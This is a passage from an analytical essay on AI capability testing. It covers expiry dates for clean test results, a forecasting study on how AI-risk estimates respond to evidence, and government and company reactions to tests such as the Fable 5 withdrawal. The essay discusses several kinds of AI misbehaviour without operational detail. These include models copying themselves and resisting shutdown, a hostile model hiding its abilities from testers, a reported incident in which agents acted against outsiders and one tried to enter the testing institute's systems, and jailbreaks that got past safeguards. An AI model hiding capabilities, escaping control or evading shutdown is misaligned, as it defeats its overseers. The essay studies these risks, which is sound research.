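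Later testing can also detect a change only if the testers have a hard enough test and access to the model. UK AISI had both in November 2026, when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before release. Two months earlier, it did not have early access to several new models.

### Giving a result an expiry date

Testers could print an expiry date on a clean result if they first decided what level of ability would worry them. The date then depends on how far the best model is from that level and how fast models are improving:

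months until expiry = doubling time × log₂(feared task length ÷ current time horizon)

Suppose that, after a generous allowance for better tools and larger budgets, the best model has a time horizon of 14 hours, and an expert would need 100 hours to carry out the attack that the testers fear. The horizon would have to grow about sevenfold, or 2.8 doublings, to reach 100 hours. At the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the result would stay true for about ten months. It would last only about five months if that pace doubled, and almost two years if each doubling took eight months.

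Ten months is less time than it seems. If a new range takes five months to build, work on the next one has to start within five months of the last test. The formula also assumes steady growth, whereas GPT-6 Astra solved in every completed run a range that GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve at all. An expiry date should therefore be the latest date on which anyone relies on a result, and some events should end it sooner:

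- A developer releases a clearly stronger model.
- New agent software substantially raises the tested model's score.
- For a result that relies on safeguards, four months have passed since any closed model reached the ability in question. Four months is the short end of the lag that UK AISI measured.

For hacking, a reasonable schedule would be to test every major model before release and repeat the tests on the strongest available models every three months, slightly less than one doubling time. The repeat tests should also include the older model, equipped with the best current tools, so that testers can separate improvements in software from improvements in models. They also need to keep some tasks unchanged. UK AISI compared open and closed models on 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could use older results. On ranges, testers should record how many steps a model completes, because a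 model that completes most of them may finish after the next upgrade. Biology needs its own schedule, since laboratory skills may not improve at the same rate as hacking.

The NCSC already puts end dates on its forecasts. One assessment covered the effect of AI on cyber threats up to 2027, and the newer *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* runs to 2028. The agency issued the second before the first expired, as it should when the subject moves faster than expected.

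The o1 report could have included an expiry date for its hacking results. Using the eight-month doubling time that UK AISI later measured, a tester willing to allow for one doubling would have set that date at August 2025.

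## Whether forecasters change their estimates after capability tests

If clean test results reassure people, their estimates of AI risk should fall. The simplest check would be to compare the same people's estimates before and after they read the reports on Sonnet and o1. The evidence here is less direct. In April and May 2023, more than a year before the joint tests, the Forecasting Research Institute paid people who disagreed about AI to work out which future events would change their minds. One of those events was a test result. Their answers show how they expected to react to a test, which may differ from how they would react.

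### Eight weeks of argument

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. It followed a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely and hardly persuaded each other. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records on short-term forecasting questions, mostly about world politics. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

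*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project that brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Participants wrote forecasts, argued on a forum and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

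The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI disaster that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors recovered.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
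|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Most participants changed their estimates. In the concerned group, six lowered theirs and nobody raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The typical concerned participant still thought catastrophe was more than 150 times as likely as the typical sceptic did.

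Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason. By the end, each side could list most of the other's best arguments in similar terms. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one exception. When the sceptics summarised the concerned group's case, they left out its first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

### How the study ranked the questions

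The organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's forecast on a larger question. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four. For each one, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The organisers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no, since the two estimates, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average to the person's current estimate.

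They then ranked the questions in two ways. The value of information is how much one person expects to learn about catastrophe from the answer:

value of information = P(yes) × *D*(estimate after yes, estimate now) + P(no) × *D*(estimate after no, estimate now)

Here *D* measures how far an estimate has moved. If it goes from *p* to *q*:

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

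In the study's worked example, an imaginary forecaster called Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate rises to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, *D* is about 0.0080 for the rise and 0.0027 for the fall. The value of information is therefore 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

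Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217 for Alice, the most that any question could have. The question about self-copying AI is worth 2.1% of that, even though the answer would move her estimate by eight points in one direction or four in the other. It would still rank among the best questions for the concerned group.

The value of discrimination measures how much an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. If their estimates are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is *D*(*a*, *b*) + *D*(*b*, *a*). The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the average disagreement after the answer. The two people usually differ about how likely a yes is, so the calculation uses a compromise between their probabilities. A negative value means the answer should increase their disagreement.

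### The best question for narrowing the gap

One question was expected to narrow the gap between sceptics and concerned participants more often than any other. It asked whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Counting its ten-minute and hour-long versions together, it ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. No other question ranked first for more than seven pairs.

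Blake and Yael (both pseudonyms) were the pair in the middle of the ranking. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael put it at 22.9%.

| | Chance of a yes | Estimate now | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

A no would narrow the gap, but a yes would widen it, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A compromise between their two probabilities puts the chance of a yes at 22.2%. Rosenberg and colleagues give the expected gap after the answer as 21.48 points, or 5.35% less than before. A plain average of the two possible gaps is about 21.7 points. The published figure seems to come from applying the 5.35% fall in their logarithmic measure to the original gap of 22.7 points. By either calculation, the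 best question in the study would narrow the gap by about one point on average.

The expected gap between Blake's and Yael's estimates depends on whose probabilities one uses. It is 20.9 points using Blake's and still 22.7 using Yael's. Under Bayes' rule, Yael can't expect to move in either direction on average, and Blake barely moves whatever the test finds. Blake, the sceptic, therefore expects Yael's estimate of the risk to fall on average.

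### What a clean result would do

For the two groups as a whole, the main results were as follows.

| Group | Chance of a yes | Estimate now | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 1% | 0.10% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the rows may not average out as one person's answers would. An appendix to the study gives different estimates after a yes, 0.25% for the sceptics and 30.5% for the concerned group. So it is unclear whether a yes would multiply the typical sceptic's estimate by ten or by only two and a half.

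If the tests kept finding no dangerous capability, the median sceptic would not change their estimate, because they already expected that result. The median concerned participant would lower theirs by about two percentage points, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. Yael's odds of catastrophe would be multiplied by 0.81. A clean result from a test that detects a capability only 20% of the time when it is present would reduce the odds that a model has that capability by about the same factor.

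That modest fall would also have to account for every test between 2023 and the end of 2030. If thirty clean reports contributed equally to the 3.5-point fall, each would lower Yael's estimate by about a tenth of a point. The reports on Sonnet and o1 should lower it by less, because they bore on this question only indirectly, through the programming and hacking skills that a model would need to copy itself. A forecaster like Yael could have read both reports in December 2024 and left the estimate unchanged without being inconsistent.

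Some forecasters would change their estimates much more than the medians show. In the table below, the estimates after a "no" are derived from each person's other answers.

| Forecaster | Group | Chance of a yes | Estimate now | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | Sceptic | 3.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.34% |
| Kim | Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.02% | 5% | 0.015% |
| Ume | Concerned | 6% | 60% | 3% | 64% |

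Gus would cut the estimate of AI risk by about a third if the answer were no, a larger proportional cut than Yael's. Kim thought a yes was extremely unlikely but would raise the estimate 250-fold if it happened, because a single mistake or one angry person might then release an AI that spread like a virus.

Ume would become more worried if tests found no dangerous abilities. Ume thinks testers would be reckless to give a powerful, hostile system the chance to show these abilities, and that such a system would be foolish to reveal them. Ume would therefore take a finding of dangerous abilities mostly as a sign that the model was on humanity's side and was demonstrating its skills on request. Another concerned participant would lower their risk estimate from 25% to 17% if tests found these abilities, which implies a rise to about 30% if they did not. Some of the group also thought that finding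 dangerous abilities would show that testing worked, or would push governments to act.

This position is odd but coherent. It means that at least two of the eleven most worried people could not have found a clean result on this question reassuring. Anyone who publishes such a result to calm the debate should expect it to make a few readers more worried.

### What would count as a yes

The question's full terms are stricter than its short form. It resolves yes only if there is credible evidence that METR, or a project with similar goals, has shown that state-of-the-art models have three abilities, either in real-world conditions or in a close simulation. A model must be able to make detailed, workable plans for duplicating itself without direct human help, obtain what it needs to run and replicate, and resist being shut down outside a controlled environment. The testing project sets its own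 standard for success, and a panel decides if several projects disagree.

The third condition is the most ambiguous. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study saw more than one way to interpret the condition. The commenter thought that, under the more demanding interpretation, a model that needs specialised hardware would have to do work that takes a team of human engineers. Two of the concerned participants with low forecasts also said shutdown was the difficult part, because copies running on rented computers leave records that people can trace.

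The agents acted against outsiders in UK AISI's July 2026 incident, and another model tried to get into the institute's own systems. Both events are more alarming than anything in the 2024 reports. But a yes requires a finding that a model can copy itself, supply itself and stay running while people try to stop it, and neither event established all three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, judged that current systems could not escape human control.

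The question resolves as "no" if capable testers try hard for years and find nothing, but also if nobody runs a suitable test or the results stay secret. Only the first outcome is good evidence that the capability is absent. Forecasters in 2023 had to guess how much testing would take place, and the later American decision to keep test results within government raises the chance of an uninformative "no".

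### What moved people during the study

No participant cited a test result as a reason for changing their estimate, although OpenAI had just released GPT-4 and many people were watching what it could do. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. Another lowered their estimate after finding that early humans had driven fewer related species to extinction than the participant had assumed.

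One sceptic doubled an estimate because most other people's were higher. Another saw a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years, realised that the change would almost certainly be upward, and raised it tenfold at once. Carlsmith recommends this correction to people who can see which way future evidence will push them. The same sceptic later raised the forecast again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

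These changes fit poorly with participants' own predictions of how they would react to policy. The concerned group expected only a small effect, with a median estimate of 20% if the United States put at least four of twelve proposed AI policies into effect by 2030 and about 23% otherwise. The median participant in each group expected no change from a law requiring tests before release. Yet several people cut their estimates within weeks because politicians had started to take the subject seriously, before any of those policies existed.

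People may therefore respond to real events more than they predict, and this could be true of test results too. Reading the transcript of a model copying itself might change a forecaster's estimate more than they expected in 2023, when they could only imagine a testing group publishing a worrying finding.

The predictions were also unstable. One question asked whether two AI disasters would occur within three years, the second worse than the first. The concerned participants' median estimate of catastrophe if this happened was 37% when they had ten minutes to consider it and 17% when they had an hour, so the same event raised their estimate of the risk in one case and lowered it in the other. With only eleven people in each group, a few changed answers can produce a shift this large. The estimate of 22.8% after a clean record is therefore best read as "a little lower" rather than as an exact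 figure.

### Forecasting records and risk estimates

Forecasters have since seen many advances in AI capabilities that could have changed their estimates. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

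Todd (2026) found the same pattern in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd thinks anyone who assumed that what those leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well. He underestimated progress too. In March 2025 he projected what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if past trends continued, and progress was faster than that.

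Some of the people most worried about AI expected faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario described extremely fast progress leading to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July put the figure at about 75%. Forecasters in the laboratory trial had similarly overestimated how many novices would succeed.

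Scores like these don't show whether anyone changed their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. A question in the 2023 study will show this in 2030. Participants estimated the chance that the median superforecaster from the tournament, surveyed again that year, would give AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The median sceptic's answer was 5%, and the median concerned participant's was 30%.

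It is not obvious that superforecasters should move that far. Both groups already thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. A sceptic who thought extinction unlikely because killing everyone is very hard can reasonably keep the same estimate after learning that AI is ten years ahead of schedule.

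The concerned group's median date for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also gave estimates for a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
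| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

The sceptics thought AI posed a substantial risk, but mostly after 2100. One said the estimate would be very different for the 22nd century or later. If progress is fast enough to bring the next century's risk into this one, their estimate for the period before 2100 should rise from about 8% to nearly 20%. For anyone who holds this view, the jump in hacking ability between 2024 and 2026 is evidence about when the risk will arrive, even if no test found a capability that could end civilisation.

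By the same argument, a test that finds no dangerous capability should be reassuring when it shows that progress is slower than expected. The results for Sonnet and o1 could have reassured someone who had predicted expert-level hacking by the end of 2024. A superforecaster who expected slow progress had little reason to be reassured, because the results seemed to match that expectation.

### Why estimates move so little

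The best explanation is that most capability tests provide little evidence about the question these people were answering. One rejected crux was whether, by 2030, AI would play an essential part in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks and a security breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. The median concerned participant gave a 21% chance of catastrophe whether or not that happened. If real AI attacks on that scale would not change their estimates, the results of 40 hacking challenges shouldn't either.

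Carlsmith's limit on expected changes also applies to sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to their estimate ever reaching 1%, so they must expect only a small change in percentage points, however open-minded they are. This is a reason to ask sceptics how much a surprising result would change their estimate, as well as how much change they expect on average.

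Rosenberg and colleagues put more weight on worldview. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived, and trusted such arguments more. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on every subject or only on this one, which might be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, since the historical record alone can't support the prediction.

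Forecasters' worldviews explain the initial gap between their estimates better than they explain the lack of change afterwards. People who distrust theory and want demonstrations should be the easiest to persuade with a test, and some of the sceptics said they would change their estimates if a test found a dangerous capability.

Both groups also expected to learn from the views of people like themselves. For the sceptics, the most informative question before 2030 was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. For the middle pair on this question, learning the answer should increase their disagreement by about 10%.

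Forecasters may be right to change their estimates when several well-informed people change theirs, because those people have probably learned something. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is a likelier explanation than social pressure. A clean test result could therefore have a larger effect than its direct one. A concerned participant who would lower their estimate by only two points after years of clean tests might lower it much further if the tests persuaded researchers the participant trusted.

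It is harder to show that forecasters interpret test results in a biased way. Two sceptics said before any result existed that safety organisations have a motive to announce dangerous capabilities, and one of them, Blake, would hardly react to a test that found one. Ume, on the other side, had a reason to distrust a test that found none. Each could be protecting a belief or could be right about the testers. The nuclear power experiment that Jern and colleagues reanalysed had the same problem, because both sides' reactions made sense under some set of honest assumptions.

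People's reactions to test results can be checked for consistency. If an organisation wants to find danger, its warnings are weaker evidence and its clean results are stronger. A sceptic who discounts METR's warnings for this reason should therefore give more weight to its clean results. A concerned reader who thinks that testers want to please the companies should give less weight to clean results and more to warnings. Neither reason justifies discounting only the results one dislikes, whoever produced them.

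Small changes in belief are common outside AI as well. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had worked with their opponents reported whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Those scholars had often run new experiments together. The participants in the 2023 study mostly exchanged arguments they could have read before, so it isn't surprising that they still disagreed widely.

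A single probability can also hide what a person has learned. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that people are uncertain about AI mainly because they lack knowledge, and that probability isn't always the best way to express this. It gives the example of a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six.

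Suppose someone checks one of the three doubtful sides and finds it blank. The upper figure falls to three in six, and the lower one doesn't change. Clean test results may often work the same way. A forecaster who reads that Sonnet could not finish an apprentice-level attack even with hints has ruled something out, but may still give the same estimate of catastrophe as before. A survey would have to ask for the highest risk a person still considers plausible, as well as their best guess, to detect that kind of learning.

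## Whether test results change government and company decisions

Governments and AI companies rarely publish a probability of catastrophe, so outsiders mostly have to judge their reactions to tests by what they do next. Between 2025 and 2026, companies added safeguards or limited releases when tests found a danger or could not exclude one, and the US government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. No comparable action followed the tests that found no dangerous capability in Sonnet and o1.

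### What a decision reveals about an estimate

A decision shows only whether an estimate is above or below the level at which acting becomes worthwhile. Suppose a company can add safeguards for $10 million, and they would prevent half of all disasters in which someone misuses the model, each costing $10 billion. If *p* is the chance of such a disaster without them, the safeguards are worth their price when:

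*p* × 0.5 × $10 billion > $10 million

The company should add the safeguards whenever its estimate, *p*, is above 0.2%. A clean test result that cut the estimate from 10% to 1.1% would therefore leave the decision unchanged, despite the large change in belief. An alarm that raised the estimate from 0.1% to 0.3% would change the decision, even though the estimate moved much less.

Companies also act for commercial and political reasons. Early in 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with that plan. A company in this position may offer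 the government more testing because it is worried about its models, its share sale or both.

### After the clean results of 2024

Both models were already on sale when the institutes published their reports, so the reports can't have influenced either release. The initial findings could have, because the companies received them before release. But the companies had granted access voluntarily and neither institute could block a release, so nobody knows what would have happened if the tests had found that a model could hack at an expert level.

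OpenAI's system card for o1 left out the institutes' results, so the company's published case for the release relied on other evidence. The worst finding of 2024 was that testers could routinely get around Sonnet's safeguards, but Anthropic did not withdraw the model. Sonnet's modest capabilities may have made this weakness seem tolerable.

The clean result for Sonnet affected its release only if Anthropic would have delayed the model after a bad one, and outsiders would see an on-time release either way. To tell whether the tests made a difference, they would need to know beforehand which results would stop a release, and in 2024 the institutes had set no such threshold.

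### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to strengthen a model's protections if the model reaches a danger threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic therefore needs its own tests to find no dangerous capability if it is to keep using the weaker protections.

Anthropic's tests ruled out the need for stronger protections on Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. Because Anthropic could not rule out dangerous capability in Claude Opus 4, it released that model in May 2025 with stronger protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed them, and gives no test score as the reason for the decision. Anthropic said it might remove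 the protections if later tests put the model below the threshold.

The new measures included filters that screen conversations in real time and more than 100 security controls against theft. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the model's very large files. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started preparing before it needed these measures because it expected models in the near future to be more likely to reach the threshold. Anthropic didn't apply the stronger protections to Sonnet 3.7 because its test result was clean, but it kept building them.

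In July 2025, OpenAI similarly chose to treat ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as having "High" biological capability. The company defines this as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this and called the decision precautionary. One of its researchers, quoted by Fortune (2025), said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without comprehensive safeguards, but admitted that the company couldn't be sure they were needed.

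AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review of the system card, found that the system performed about as well as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests. Under the joint reports' standard, which compares a model with earlier ones, that would have been a clean result. OpenAI instead asked whether it could rule out a fixed level of danger, and it could not. It treated GPT-5 the same way and explained why in almost the same words in the *GPT-5* system card.

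Companies have also made smaller changes when testers found specific faults. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's filters before the company released Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic credits these findings with helping it improve its defences. Such findings are easy to act on because they identify something to repair, and the company can repair it without giving up a release.

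### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview for general sale because it found the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting weaknesses in existing software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies and organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation so that they could use the model to secure important software (Anthropic, 2026).

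Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic had never published such a document without selling the model. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic itself, which could benefit from a reputation for building powerful models. But UK AISI's results on The Last Ones that month supported the main claim.

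The restriction changed who could use these abilities and under what conditions, but it did not last. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners, while Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, accepting that this would annoy customers. The US government intervened within three days of the release.

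### The executive order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model would count as a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for access. Under that framework, companies could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release.

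The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) traces the order to the discovery of Mythos's capabilities. Mythos is therefore the clearest example of a positive finding that changed national policy, especially because, on its first day in office, the administration had rescinded a Biden-era requirement to submit safety tests. The new order still ruled out "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

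On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says that the government gave no details of the security concern in its letter and had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

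The evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

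If that is right, Amazon had shown that the safeguards could fail, but not that the failure gave an attacker anything new. The failure was also unsurprising, because Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks would probably work. It had set the filters to block a wide range of requests so that a small breach would let through only harmless ones. If researchers would find a narrow jailbreak in 95% of models that are too dangerous to release and in 90% of those that aren't, finding one should raise the estimated probability that a model is too dangerous from 10% to only 10.5%.

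This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. Officials could reasonably have worried more about what else the same method might unlock in a model with Mythos-level skills than about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. They may also have had other evidence. On the day of the launch, Xander Davies of UK AISI wrote that within a few hours the institute had built a jailbreak that drew malicious answers from Fable 5. After two more days of testing, the jailbreak sometimes worked for malicious tasks with several steps. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported these results but could not establish whether they had contributed to the order.

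The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before its launch. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Those results did not protect the model when a single adverse report came three days after its release.

### How the government lifted the restrictions

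On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and customers had the model back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but the filter also stopped more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as the Miami Herald reported.

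This is the best example of a reassuring test result that seems to have changed a government decision. But according to Anthropic, CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the tests do little to explain why the government withdrew the model. The new filter dealt with the one technique that had alarmed officials. Anthropic also promised government testers more early access, help from its staff and computing power for their research, which may have mattered as much as the test.

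Politics could have affected both the withdrawal and the return. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove. The company later chose other executives to lead the talks in Washington, a choice the Miami Herald describes as an attempt to reduce friction.

### GPT-5.6

The next restriction came before release, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had made such a request before an American model's launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The phrase compares GPT-5.6 to another company's model but doesn't describe a measured danger,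 and the source cited no test score.

OpenAI published some fairly reassuring evidence. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking danger. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce one that worked. OpenAI had also spent 700,000 hours of processor time looking for weaknesses in its own safeguards. It still agreed to the limited release on June 26, while objecting to the arrangement as a long-term default.

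The government may have taken OpenAI's result into account and still wanted caution, because a model can fall short of "Critical" and be dangerous enough to justify it. Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

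Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the outcome as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models. The official's statement is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's, a week earlier, that the government had worked to "approve" Fable 5.

Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in October by the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles are not independent judgements. But Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, reached the same conclusion in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request, but the government had just forced a competitor's models off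 the market.

The comparison with licensing fairly describes the government's power, but it fits less well with how the government used test results. An applicant for a licence can usually find out what it has to show, whereas the administration kept its framework and threshold secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-5.6 passed a test on July 9 or whether officials had become comfortable with it. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based" in remarks reported by PYMNTS.

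### Why positive findings have had more effect

In these cases, positive findings changed decisions more visibly than clean results did, partly because a positive finding was stronger evidence. In the earlier example, a person who put the risk at 10% raised that estimate to 53% after a positive finding and lowered it to 9.6% after a clean result. If that person would act at 20%, only the positive finding would change the decision. An official could therefore follow Bayes' rule after both kinds of result and still appear to ignore every clean one.

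This explains the response to Mythos Preview well, since a demonstrated ability to attack real software is strong evidence. But if weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the withdrawal of Fable 5 is better explained by what officials were already paying attention to. They had been worrying about Mythos for two months, so a large company's warning about a model with the same abilities was bound to influence them more than thousands of hours of testing that had found no universal jailbreak. The existing quarrel with Anthropic probably also contributed.

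Officials also risk less by doing nothing after a test finds no dangerous capability. An official who does nothing after a reassuring report on o1 has nothing to explain, but one who does nothing after a warning will be blamed if an attack follows. The consequences of a wrong decision can also justify action when tests haven't found a dangerous capability. Unnecessary safeguards on ChatGPT agent would do OpenAI some harm, but far less than a biological attack would do to everyone else. This explanation fits the 2025 decisions better than one based on the strength of the evidence or the attention it drew.

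These cases make positive findings look more influential than they are, because a finding that leads to a restriction is more likely to make news than one that changes nothing. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 even though the model had broken into Zero Energy in UK AISI's tests. Those tests ran without the model's cyber safeguards, so they did not show that ordinary customers could do the same. By late 2026, a company that found a dangerous capability could add filters and monitoring and still sell the model.

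Tests that found no dangerous capability have had some effect when someone had to wait for the results before acting. Anthropic could release Sonnet 3.7 with its existing protections because it had judged that the model didn't need stronger ones, and the government had CAISI test Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before their full release. In 2024, nobody made the release of Sonnet or o1 depend on the institutes' results. The lack of visible effect from those results is therefore weak evidence either that officials or companies found them unconvincing or that anyone found them reassuring.
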